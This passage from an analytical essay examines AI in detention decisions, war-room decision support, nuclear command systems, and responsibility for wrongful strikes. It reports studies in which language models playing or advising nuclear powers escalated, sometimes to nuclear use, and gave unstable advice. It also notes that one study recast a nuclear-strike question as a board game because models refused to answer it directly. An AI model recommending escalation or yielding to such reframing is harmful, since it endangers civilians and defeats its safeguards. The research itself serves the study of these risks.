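A much larger share of warnings is correct when an army is deciding which of its prisoners to release. Suppose that 200 of its 1,000 prisoners would return to the fight, and that a program correctly classifies 90 per cent of them and 90 per cent of the rest. It marks 260 prisoners as dangerous, 180 of them correctly. This program is less accurate than the security service's test, but more than two thirds of its warnings are correct because dangerous people are far more common in the group it examines.

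Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, predicted in *Predicting Enemies* (2018) that armies would use such programs. American courts already used similar ones to help decide who should get bail. Deeks had found no evidence that the US military was studying them, but the military had an obvious use for them because it had detained at least 150,000 people in Afghanistan and Iraq. She returned to the subject in *Detaining by algorithm* (2019).

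The laws of war require some of these predictions. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, a state may intern civilians only for compelling reasons of security. At least twice a year, it must review the case of each foreigner interned on its own territory, and for people interned in occupied territory, it must do so every six months if possible. A state may hold prisoners of war until the fighting ends, so it doesn't have to predict what they will do. Treaties do not require regular reviews in wars against armed groups, but the United States set up its own review boards for Guantanamo, Iraq and Afghanistan.

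Deeks thinks a careful army could make better decisions with an algorithm, which might avoid some human biases and take account of more information. But she points out that an army knows little about the group it is fighting at the start of a war, and only later learns about tribal ties, suspicious travel routes and what its former prisoners did after their release. A review board also has to judge how committed a man is to his group, and whether his family would talk him out of fighting or back into it, and she expects programmers to find it hard to turn these judgments into numbers.

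The records also have a gap that more data won't fill, because an army learns whether it was right only about the prisoners it releases. The records count it as a mistake when a freed prisoner attacks the army again, but not when a program wrongly advises keeping a harmless man, who never gets the chance to prove it wrong. Officers who learn from such records, and software trained on them, will probably keep too many people locked up.

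Detention can also change the behaviour that the program is supposed to predict. Deeks cites reports that many people who later joined the Islamic State had spent time in American detention in Iraq, and that some became radicalised there. A high score may therefore be partly a prediction of how detention will change the prisoner.

Deeks warns that algorithms would create a "double black box", because outsiders already struggle to oversee or contest military operations and the algorithms' predictions are hard to explain. She wants armed forces to be open about when, why and on what legal basis they use these algorithms. In the systems she describes, the algorithm only makes a recommendation and an official must still decide. That safeguard protects people much less if the official approves recommendations as quickly as officers reportedly approved Lavender's.

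### Xinjiang

Chinese police have used software to select people for detention on a far larger scale in Xinjiang, a north-western region that is home to most of China's Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people. Their *Integrated Joint Operations Platform* combines information from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and sends officials the names of people it marks as suspicious. In 2019, Human Rights Watch analysed an app that police used to send information to the platform, and found that it treated using too much electricity, avoiding the front door and rarely socialising with neighbours as suspicious.

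In November of that year, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the *China Cables*, leaked Chinese documents that included police bulletins about the platform. According to one bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in a single week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the internment camps, and detained another 706 as criminal suspects. Together, these two groups made up about two thirds of the people flagged.

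The Chinese embassy in London called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news". It denied that Xinjiang had any detention camps, and said the vocational training centres there existed to prevent terrorism. Experts whom the journalists consulted thought the documents were genuine.

Nobody outside the Chinese government can say how many of the 24,412 were dangerous. If the platform had been as accurate as the imaginary test, and threats just as rare, about 240 of them would have been dangerous, and nearly all of the 16,389 people whom officials detained would have been harmless. This estimate assumes that the authorities were looking for terrorists. If they wanted to lock up people who prayed too often or had relatives abroad, the platform may have made few mistakes by their standards. In that case, as with the drone in Zaporizhzhia, better software would only have helped them carry out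 a wrongful policy more accurately.

The software did not settle every case. About 8,000 people on that week's list avoided detention, either because officials decided not to detain them or because nobody could find them. Many of the rules were simple enough for a clerk to apply with a card index, but even a very large staff of clerks could not have applied them to millions of people and produced a new list each week.

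### The face that matched two names

Democracies also use software to help decide whom to detain. In 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that lets agents photograph a person's face and search government databases for a match. In January 2026, the news site 404 Media reported an official's testimony about a woman immigration agents had detained in Oregon. An agent scanned her face twice, and the app returned two different names, both wrong.

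An agent who gets two conflicting answers from the app can see that something is wrong, but a single wrong match gives no such warning. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to Thompson, they added that an agent could ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app marked someone as a foreigner. Thompson is a political opponent of the administration, and practice may vary between agents. If he is right, though, the app's output is final, and a citizen wrongly marked as a foreigner cannot rebut it, even with her papers.

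### What a state owes the people it detains

A state that detains a woman owes her the reasons, a hearing at which she can answer them, and a person who can release her. A machine's score can supply part of the reasons, but it does very little to provide the hearing or a person with the power to release her.

A bare number, such as 83 out of 100, is not a reason. The Pentagon's 1982 regulation on human suspicion similarly required a "reasonable belief" to rest on facts that somebody could articulate, and said that "hunches" were not enough. A score without any facts behind it has the same flaw as a hunch, even if it is right more often.

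A program that lists the facts behind its score is better, because it at least gives the person it flags something to dispute. In 2020, Human Rights Watch described a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, in Xinjiang. Police had detained one woman for links to "sensitive countries", because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Those calls explain why the platform flagged her, but a person, not the platform, still has to argue that they justify detaining her.

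The hearing matters because the detainee often has information that the program lacks. When Human Rights Watch called the foreign number, the woman's sister answered. A scoring program can use such an explanation only if its designers provided a place to enter it, and a person still has to decide whether to believe it. A language model could process whatever she said and might produce sensible questions, but a hearing is worthless unless a good answer can change the result.

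On release, the Fourth Geneva Convention requires a court or board to reconsider a foreigner's internment "with a view to the favourable amendment of the initial decision". Running the same program on the same records would produce the same score, so it would not count as reconsideration. Like an officer who approves targets, the reviewer also needs the authority to disagree with the score and must be able to do so without fearing for her career.

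An army could, however, let a program order releases but not detentions. Few prisoners would object to being released without a hearing, but the people they might attack could have reason to. A more cautious army could use a low risk score to bring forward a prisoner's next review.

Someone an agency merely watches usually gets none of these things, because telling him would defeat the purpose, so a judge or an inspector has to ask for the reasons on his behalf. They can do this only if the agency keeps a record of why the program picked him.

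### People who can refuse

An official who can release a prisoner can usually also refuse to lock him up. Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, thinks this power to refuse protects whole societies. In his opinion article in Formosa Deportiva, he recalls that during the 2011 Egyptian uprising, President Hosni Mubarak's rule was doomed once the army made clear that it would not fire on the protesters. Roth argues that autonomous weapons would have lacked the soldiers' qualms about firing and might have kept Mubarak in power. He objects that the governments negotiating over such weapons in Geneva have produced a report that covers war but not repression.

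The argument is that no ruler can shoot or arrest thousands of people alone. Each order passes through officers, clerks and guards, who may disobey it, delay it or tell a journalist. As machines do more of this work, the ruler has to persuade fewer people.

This applies to surveillance as much as to shooting. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 90,000 people full-time in a country of some 16 million, and it still could not listen to everyone. Staff can also turn against their employers and leak files, which a search program will never do. The public learned of the NSA's PRISM programme in 2013 because Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents about it.

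Egypt is a weaker example than Roth suggests, however. Human beings did fire on the protesters in 2011, and an official inquiry counted at least 846 dead. The army also had its own reasons to abandon Mubarak, and it took power when he fell. In August 2013, being capable of qualms did not stop Egyptian security forces from killing at least 817 people in a day, by Human Rights Watch's count, when they cleared a protest camp in Cairo's Rabaa square.

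In 2011 it was the generals who refused, and a general who won't send in tanks could also refuse to send in robots. If machines replace soldiers, the lower ranks can no longer refuse, but the people who command the machines still can. Losing the lower ranks' refusals matters even so, because generals are more likely to refuse when they doubt that their conscripts would obey.

Rulers can often get round people who refuse orders. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. The army court-martialled him, and other commanders went in. In Xinjiang, a county official called Wang Yongzhi quietly released more than 7,000 people from the camps, according to Chinese documents that *The New York Times* published in 2019. The authorities removed and prosecuted him, but by then he had sent home people whom a program following its instructions would have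 kept detained.

People also refuse good orders. An army that can defy a dictator can also defy an elected government, as the Egyptian army did in July 2013 when it overthrew President Mohamed Morsi. Officials may refuse to protect a minority they dislike. In such cases, a machine that reliably carried out lawful orders would be an improvement, if the people giving the orders obeyed the law.

Rulers who use machines still need some people. Engineers have to maintain the software, and the company that supplies it may object to some uses. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) describes one such dispute, between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026. But a few dozen engineers are much easier to pay, frighten or replace than 90,000 secret policemen.

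Refusal is therefore an unreliable check, but it can work even when nobody refuses, because a ruler who thinks the guards might not obey has a reason not to give the order. More accurate software does not replace this check. It would keep the 99,990 harmless people off the security service's list, but a program that identified all of Mubarak's opponents without error would have made him more dangerous.

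## Should machines help decide whether to go to war?

A general who refuses to send robots against a crowd is refusing an order a government has already given. Similarly, by the time an officer approves a target in a war, somebody above her has decided that the country will fight. Governments may soon want a machine's help with that earlier decision too.

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, describe a shift from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room, where it would help decide whether to go to war. They think this shift is "imminent and inevitable" because governments already use AI for other decisions, fear falling behind their rivals, and can buy it from companies that now advertise it for strategic planning. They concede that the prediction is speculative. "Inevitable" seems too strong, because governments could still decline to use AI this way.

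### How going to war differs from choosing a target

A government that starts a war has to comply with the United Nations Charter, which forbids force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. These rules are separate from the laws on how armies fight, which an officer has to obey when attacking a van. The decision to go to war belongs to the state, so the state has to justify it to its citizens and to other governments. Britain's official inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq did not report until 2016.

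There are also very few precedents, and none for nuclear war between great powers. Engineers can train a vehicle recogniser on thousands of pictures and test it on thousands more. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) points out that AI depends on many opportunities for training, while war is rare and unpredictable. Suppose that in 18 of 20 past crises, a program correctly predicted whether the rival would back down. That is 90 per cent, but with so few cases its true accuracy could plausibly be anything from about 68 to 99 per cent. The records also don't show what would have happened if a government had chosen differently.

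Finally, a mistaken decision to go to war is harder to stop than a weapon's mistakes. Every killing is irreversible, but a commander who notices that a weapon keeps hitting the wrong vehicles can ground it, whereas a government that starts a war by mistake cannot end it unless the enemy also stops fighting.

The lack of precedents also means that nobody can establish that a system makes reliable decisions about war, so Thomas Simpson's argument for following a machine's surprising advice doesn't apply to those decisions.

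### How machines could enter the decision

A machine could start a war even if no one used it to help decide whether to fight. For example, a government might let software respond automatically to a cyberattack, and the response might be an act of war. James Johnson, writing for the European Leadership Network, imagines China invading Taiwan in 2027. In his scenario, Chinese drones that have lost contact with their controllers receive a warning from a group of underwater drones and attack an American aircraft carrier without a human order. The United States bombs a naval base that houses Chinese nuclear submarines. China then strikes American bases and detonates a nuclear weapon high above the sea near Hawaii.

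Johnson concludes that if armed forces automate their decisions, AI will become a "de facto strategic actor". This applies the functional claim to a whole war. In his story, though, people decide to invade Taiwan, to send drones that can attack by themselves and to bomb the naval base. The drones decide only whether to attack the carrier, but that decision brings the United States into the fighting.

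The other possibility is decision support, in which software assesses threats or compares options while leaders make the final choice. Erskine and Miller discuss four "complications" that could follow from either arrangement.

One risk is that states would misread each other. A government that threatens a rival assumes that someone on the other side feels fear, can hold back and understands signals. Erskine and Miller describe a scenario by Ashley Deeks in which an autonomous underwater vehicle cannot work out what a warning shot means, so the shot helps to start the fight it was meant to prevent.

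Another risk is that leaders, who are as prone to automation bias as anyone else, may lose the habit of judging for themselves. Erskine and Miller think chatbots increase this risk because people tend to assume that fluent prose comes from careful thought.

The third complication is opacity. If a government cannot explain how its software reached an assessment, it may be unable to explain why it went to war. The problem is less serious if the software finds a column of tanks in satellite pictures, because the government can publish the pictures. If the software supplies only an 80 per cent chance of attack, the government has no such evidence to show. Later inquiries would suffer too, because they rely on the minutes and memos people write while they deliberate. Even complete logs of what a ministry asked the software would not record why ministers believed the answers.

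The last complication, Erskine and Jenny Davis argue, is that a government may become worse at learning from experience and less responsive to criticism from abroad as AI spreads through it. This would be a serious loss on Erskine's view, which treats states as moral agents because they can reflect and change course. This complication is also the hardest of the four to test, since few governments have used such systems for long.

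### What Stanislav Petrov did

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and gave the report its highest reliability rating. Within minutes it reported four more. The alarm came at a bad time, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing all 269 people aboard.

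Petrov had no power to launch anything. His job was to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real, and he told them it was false. He gave several reasons in later interviews. His training had led him to expect an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. Other staff had seen no sign of a launch, and ground radars then detected nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rising missiles. Petrov said he had never been certain and thought his chances of being right were about even.

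Petrov's story shows that a person can catch an error that a machine has missed. People often use it to argue that humans should make such decisions, but it doesn't show that people judge better in general. No country has ever launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union or the United States, so a device that always reported a false alarm would have as good a record as Petrov. To compare people with machines, we would also need to know how each would respond to a real attack.

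Petrov's main reason would have misled him in November 1979, when a training scenario got into the live American warning system and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. By his reasoning, the attack's size would have been evidence that it was real. American officers instead checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. Unlike the Patriot crews in Iraq, the people in both cases had a second source of evidence and a few minutes to use it.

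Petrov thought his colleagues, who had a purely military education, might have passed the alarm on.

### Perimeter

While Petrov was watching for an attack, Soviet engineers were developing Perimeter, a system to retaliate if an attack killed the country's leaders. It entered service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who worked on it, especially Valery Yarynich, a retired officer whose account the journalist David Hoffman used in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

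By that account, the leadership would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. The system would then check whether it could still reach the military command, while sensors monitored Soviet soil for the light, radiation and shock of nuclear explosions. If it lost contact and the sensors detected explosions, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. If they gave the order, special rockets would fly across the country and radio launch commands to the surviving missiles.

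Monitoring and transmission were automatic, but people made the final decision. According to Yarynich, Soviet planners considered a version without the officers and rejected it. In other accounts, Perimeter could launch by itself, and outsiders cannot check which is right. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service, but Russia has not published how much of it is now automatic.

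Cut off in a bunker, the officers would have little to go on except the system's output, so it is debatable how much they would really decide. One of them might still refuse, but for the others that output would nearly settle the matter.

Yarynich nevertheless thought Perimeter made nuclear war less likely. Leaders who received a doubtful warning did not have to launch before the missiles landed. They could switch the system on and wait, knowing that it would retaliate if the attack was real. This is a good argument, because automation can give people more time to think, but it depends on the system never mistaking an accident for an attack. The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret, so it could calm Soviet leaders but not deter American ones.

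### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries in a war game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Developers have long since replaced the models used in both studies.

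In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen. The side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Any nuclear-level action, even a threat, carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that escalated it by up to three steps.

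Each model played 14 sides, including both sides of its game against itself. The table converts Payne's percentages into the number of sides that reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

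Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, which may be slightly too high. His scale ranks a threat against cities above a limited nuclear strike, so a side that only made the threat seems to count as having used nuclear weapons.

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents under the game's rules, since the model had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in a scenario that described the enemy as preparing to strike first. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession. The mildest action chosen was to return forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

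The rules explain some of this. A side that held back while its opponent advanced lost ground automatically, and in one scenario the models read that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate". People who wanted to win might have played much the same way. A greater worry is how much GPT-5.2's behaviour changed with the circumstances. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use on one of the six sides it played without a deadline, and on all eight it played with one. The games with deadlines also had different and often more desperate scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the stakes.

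Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether language makes a difference. Nine models advised a country called Alpha on its last move in a contest for a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory with no possible retaliation. Touchent presented the contest as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Five of the nine models recommended launching in at least two thirds of runs under every condition, even when Alpha was going to win anyway.

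Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched less readily. When Alpha was already winning, the model launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Touchent then kept the English prompt and told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. The prompt left out harm to civilians and every other downside of a launch, so these rates are weak evidence of what the model would tell a president. But the strategic situation was identical each time, so the language should not have changed the model's advice.

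Jensen and colleagues ran by far the largest of these tests. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, varied the country and the wording, and put each version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose actual use less than 2 per cent of the time. The average rate of threats and use combined was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States, although some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

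Payne's 95 per cent is the share of games that included nuclear use, while the figure of under 2 per cent is a share of single answers. His games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, it would occur in nearly half of all games. Payne's rules, which rewarded escalation, and the different models he used may account for much of the remaining gap between the two figures.

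### What a simulation can show

None of these experiments can show how often a model would recommend war to a real government. Payne's models played leaders instead of advising them. Jensen and colleagues have no answers from people to the same questions, so nobody knows whether officials would have been more cautious than the models. A ministry's system would have its own instructions and access to secret documents, so it might behave differently.

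Simulations are better at showing whether advice is stable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model each escalation question five times, changing only the order of the options, it gave the same answer every time in just 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent of cases, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Advice that depends on which run a leader happens to see is unreliable, whatever the right answer is. Officials could easily check for this by asking their own system each question many times, varying the wording and language.

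Consistent advice can still be bad. Of the eight models, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent on escalation, and it also chose nuclear use most often.

### Advice and excuses

The best argument for consulting machines is that leaders often decide badly without them. The psychologist Irving Janis, who popularized the term *groupthink*, described how President Kennedy's advisers kept their doubts to themselves before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. A program has no career to protect, so a president could use it to generate arguments against a plan that all the advisers support. It could also search for options that tired people have overlooked.

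Whether a model would find options the government has missed depends on how officials put the question. Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 partly by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. An adviser that behaved like the models in Payne's games would never have suggested such a concession. But when Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a small sample of questions, many proposed combinations, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. It is probably better to ask a model what the government has missed than to make it choose from a list.

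Software could also give leaders more time. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a program that recognised within seconds that the warning came from sunlight on clouds would have resolved most of Petrov's dilemma. The benefit disappears if the government uses the saved minutes to respond faster instead of checking the warning, or if its rival speeds up as well.

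However, leaders may defer to the machine. Erskine and Miller note that American intelligence is split among 18 organisations and that each might use its own AI, so a president could face several conflicting assessments during a crisis. They see this as a problem, but it may be better than a single confident answer, because disagreement forces the president to ask for reasons. Having several assessments would help much less if the organisations had all bought the same model, since their agreement would then be little evidence that they were right.

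Leaders may also use the machine as an excuse. Günther Anders accused people of handing decisions to computers to avoid responsibility for them, and unstable advice makes this easier. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, a minister who wants that recommendation and asks ten times has an 89 per cent chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). He can then show the cabinet that answer and leave out the others.

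A government can keep most of the benefits and avoid much of the danger if it uses machines to find evidence, objections and options, but not to recommend whether to fight. Ministers can check a satellite picture or answer an objection, but they cannot check a recommendation given without reasons, and no record of past wars is long enough to justify trusting one. Some danger would remain, because a program that selects the evidence can still influence the decision.

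### Promises about nuclear weapons

Some governments have agreed, at least in words, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and the United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022.

The statement by Biden and Xi is a political commitment, not a treaty. It includes no inspections, which would be hard to design because neither country will show the other its command software. Biden left office two months after making it. In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues still counted the United States and China among the seven nuclear-armed states that have promised human control in some form, along with Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states not on that list.

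Governments can easily promise that a human will decide whether to launch missiles, because hardly any of them want a machine to do it. But a president would keep that promise even if she approved whatever the software recommended after a few minutes with an assessment she couldn't follow. In its planning guidance, the United States goes further and promises to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing" the president's decision as well as carrying it out. That should rule out sending her computer output that no analyst has seen, but the analyst may be no better able to check it than she is.

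AI could also make nuclear war more likely without advising anyone. Erskine and Miller warn that better surveillance might expose submarines and mobile missiles that are now hard to find. A government that expected to lose its weapons in a first strike would have a reason to use them early, and people could make that decision themselves. The promise also does not cover the conventional fighting that might lead to nuclear use. In Johnson's story, the drones attack the carrier without a human order, but China would still have kept the promise if a person then ordered the explosion near Hawaii.

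## How should responsibility be divided among commanders, builders and states?

Promising that a human will make the final decision doesn't settle who is responsible if that decision is wrong. The officer who approves a strike may be relying on software and a screen that other people designed, under a time limit her commander set. According to the allocation claim, people must assign responsibility anew once a system makes the decisions. Many soldiers and lawyers would reply that the chain of command and the laws of war already assign it. We can test the claim by taking one wrongful strike and examining the part each contributor played.

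### A van with pipes on its roof

Suppose an army wants software that recognises vans carrying rockets. A company pays workers to label 200,000 pictures of vans "armed" or "unarmed", at a few seconds each, with no way to answer "unsure". The developer's instructions are to treat long tubes on a roof as rockets, so one labeller marks dozens of plumbers' vans as armed. The developer trains the program on these pictures and tests it in a desert, where it wrongly flags 1 in 100 unarmed vans as armed. She writes in the manual that nobody has tested it in towns.

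The program gives each van a confidence score. The integrator, an engineer who fits the program into the army's targeting system, leaves the score off the screen to keep the map tidy. The defence ministry skips its usual legal review. The commander reads the manual, orders crews to use the program in a town anyway, and gives them ten seconds per target. An operator sees a red square around a van with tubes on its roof and approves the strike, which kills a plumber and his two daughters.

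| | What they controlled | What they could know | Which responsibility fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | One answer per picture | That some tubes might be pipes | Causal, with almost no blame |
| Developer | The guide, the tests and the manual | That the guide forced people to guess | Duty to test and warn, and blame for the guide |
| Integrator | What the operator sees | That the score existed and operators couldn't see it | Duty to pass on warnings, and blame for hiding one |
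| Commander | Where crews used the program, and the ten seconds | That nobody had tested it in towns | Blame, accountability and perhaps criminal liability |
| Operator | One approval | What a red square and ten seconds could show | Duty to refuse if in doubt, with little blame |
| State | The purchase, the review and the rules | Whatever its officials knew or could have found out | Liability to compensate, and accountability to parliament |

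The commander could have worked out more than the table shows, using only the manual and a rough idea of the traffic. Suppose 400 unarmed vans and four armed ones drive through the town each day. Even at the desert error rate, the program would flag about four harmless vans along with the four armed ones, so half the red squares would be wrong.

The integrator is easy to overlook, but he may deserve more blame than the developer. The developer assumed operators would see the score, the commander assumed a red square indicated high confidence, and only the integrator knew that both were mistaken.

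None of this requires a new kind of responsibility or a share for the program. But talk of "dividing" responsibility is misleading, because only some kinds can be divided. If a court orders $600,000 in compensation, the shares have to add up to $600,000. Blame has no fixed total, so the commander's ten-second rule was just as reckless whether or not the integrator had also hidden the score.

Somebody has to divide duties in advance. Unless the contract or the army's rules required the integrator to keep the score on the screen, he can say that nobody made it his job. The allocation claim seems right about duties like his, but it is less convincing about blame, which we can often assign by asking what each person did and knew.

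### What the laws of war already require

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If they are in doubt about a building normally used by civilians, such as a school or a house, they must presume it is civilian. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military.

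"Feasible" allows for the pressures of battle, but the commander chose the ten-second limit herself. If the van had been parked for an hour and threatened nobody, the operator could feasibly have taken ten minutes. So this rule applies well to the commander, and to the operator to the extent that she had a real choice. It hardly applies to the developer or the integrator, who neither planned nor decided on this attack.

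Article 36 of the same treaty applies earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ministry in our example broke this rule if the program counts as a "means or method". A ministry might argue that software which only recommends targets is neither.

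Dennis Müller, Maurice Chiodo and Mitja Sienknecht, who study how governments take up AI, think Article 36 arguably covers even software that advises on going to war. In the preprint *Integrators at War* (2025), they add that no review of such software can be conclusive, because nobody can fully determine in advance what it will do. That seems too pessimistic for software that recognises vans. A reviewer doesn't need to predict every output to see that a program nobody has tested in towns shouldn't choose targets there. The greater weakness of Article 36 reviews is that each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result.

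To convict someone of a war crime, prosecutors must also prove the *mental element*, meaning what the accused knew and intended. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a crime if someone intentionally directs the attack against them. An operator who believes she is looking at rockets has no such intention. In 2003, however, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough. By that standard, our commander might be guilty, because she went ahead even though half the red squares were likely to be wrong.

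In practice, armies tend to take the narrower view. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but prosecuted none, and the general who announced the findings explained that war crimes are typically intentional acts.

### Why a machine is not a subordinate

Command responsibility looks like the natural way round this problem. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under her control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. It is much easier for prosecutors to prove that a commander should have known about a crime than that she intended it.

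Command responsibility makes a commander liable for a subordinate's crime that she failed to prevent or punish. A program cannot commit a crime, because it has no guilty mind, and a commander cannot court-martial it. If the operator committed no crime either, the doctrine does not apply, and the commander could be convicted only for what she herself did and knew.

A general can go to prison for carelessly failing to notice that her soldiers are murdering prisoners, but probably not for carelessly failing to notice that her software attacks civilians. Her fault is much the same in both cases. Lawmakers could remove the difference, without treating the software as a soldier, by making it an offence to use a weapon without taking reasonable steps to learn how often it attacks civilians.

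State responsibility avoids the problem because it does not require a guilty individual. Under the articles the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Its soldiers' acts count as its own even if the soldiers exceed their orders. People bought the program, installed it and ordered its use, so the state could not escape responsibility by saying the software had picked the van.

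However, there must be a breach. If everyone had taken all feasible precautions and the missile had still killed the plumber, the state would normally owe his family nothing. Even when a family is owed something, it often has no court where it can claim it. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of some of the dead sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. An American appeals court rejected both claims in 1992, partly because it held that weapons makers owe no duty of care to the people their weapons are fired at. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

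### Command that nobody can delegate

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter from a US Defense Department training and research centre, Lukas Filler argues that responsibility follows authority. His example is a navy captain who loses her command if her ship negligently collides with another while she is asleep in her cabin. She delegated the steering but is still responsible for it. Filler thinks the same holds for a commander who lets software carry out part of an attack. If nobody can answer for the result, he blames a "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not the technology.

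Filler concludes from this that a commander must know where a system's training data is thin, how the system fails and in which conditions it is reliable. If she can't explain these things, she has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. Our commander would fail this test. He also holds developers responsible for foreseeable limitations and biases, operators for judging the situation in front of them, and states for the legal framework.

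The comparison with the captain is good as long as we remember that the navy takes away her ship but doesn't normally send her to prison. Filler's "command responsibility" is therefore mostly a professional standard, which is why it can be stricter than the criminal law. But it suits ships better than software, because a captain can drill her crew and watch them work, whereas a commander usually can't inspect 200,000 labelled pictures. Filler answers that nobody may ethically use a system they cannot reliably understand in the conditions at hand.

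Filler admits that refusing to use an AI system may also be wrong. A commander may reject one that is more precise and tightly constrained but less proven, and choose a slower or less discriminating human method because it is more predictable. Filler thinks that in that case she is accepting avoidable deaths to keep her conscience clean. So his rule establishes who must answer for her decision, but she can't always use it to decide what to do. It also does little for the victims' families, who gain nothing when a colonel loses a promotion.

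### Duties across the life of the system

*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) looks at integrators, the people who work between the builders and the users. The paper is about software that helps governments decide whether to go to war, but much of it also applies to targeting. Integrators may be project managers, lawyers, or experts on how people use screens. They have to explain to developers how an army works in practice, and to users what the software's output means.

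Müller and his colleagues give Japanese naval codes in the Second World War as one example. They say the mathematics of codes is generally robust, and most weaknesses come from how people use them. The Japanese reused code words, which helped the Americans discover the planned attack on Midway. A year later the Japanese transmitted the full itinerary of Admiral Yamamoto's flight, and American pilots shot him down. Müller and his colleagues think better integration would have taught the users to vary their code words and transmit as little as possible.

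They describe duties at every stage. Developers, integrators and users should agree on what the system is for before anyone builds it. They should then choose suitable training data and test the system thoroughly. Integrators should check that it complements the army's other intelligence and train the people who will use it. Somebody must maintain the system and have a plan for shutting it down. When a system fails, people commonly blame a "design fault" or "user error", but neither explanation would account for the score that disappeared from our operator's screen.

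This proposal is probably the best of the four at preventing the strike, but it is less useful after the strike has happened. Assigning the integrator a duty achieves little if nobody checks whether he carried it out, or if he has no power to delay a release that his general wants quickly.

Giving more people a duty to check can also make each of them less careful. Suppose four people check a target and each independently catches 80 per cent of errors. Only about 1 error in 600 gets past all of them (0.2⁴ = 0.0016). If each relaxes because three others are checking, and catches only 30 per cent, nearly 1 error in 4 gets through (0.7⁴ = 0.24). A list of duties therefore needs to specify what each person must check themselves, without assuming that somebody else has done it.

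### Tracking, tracing and paying

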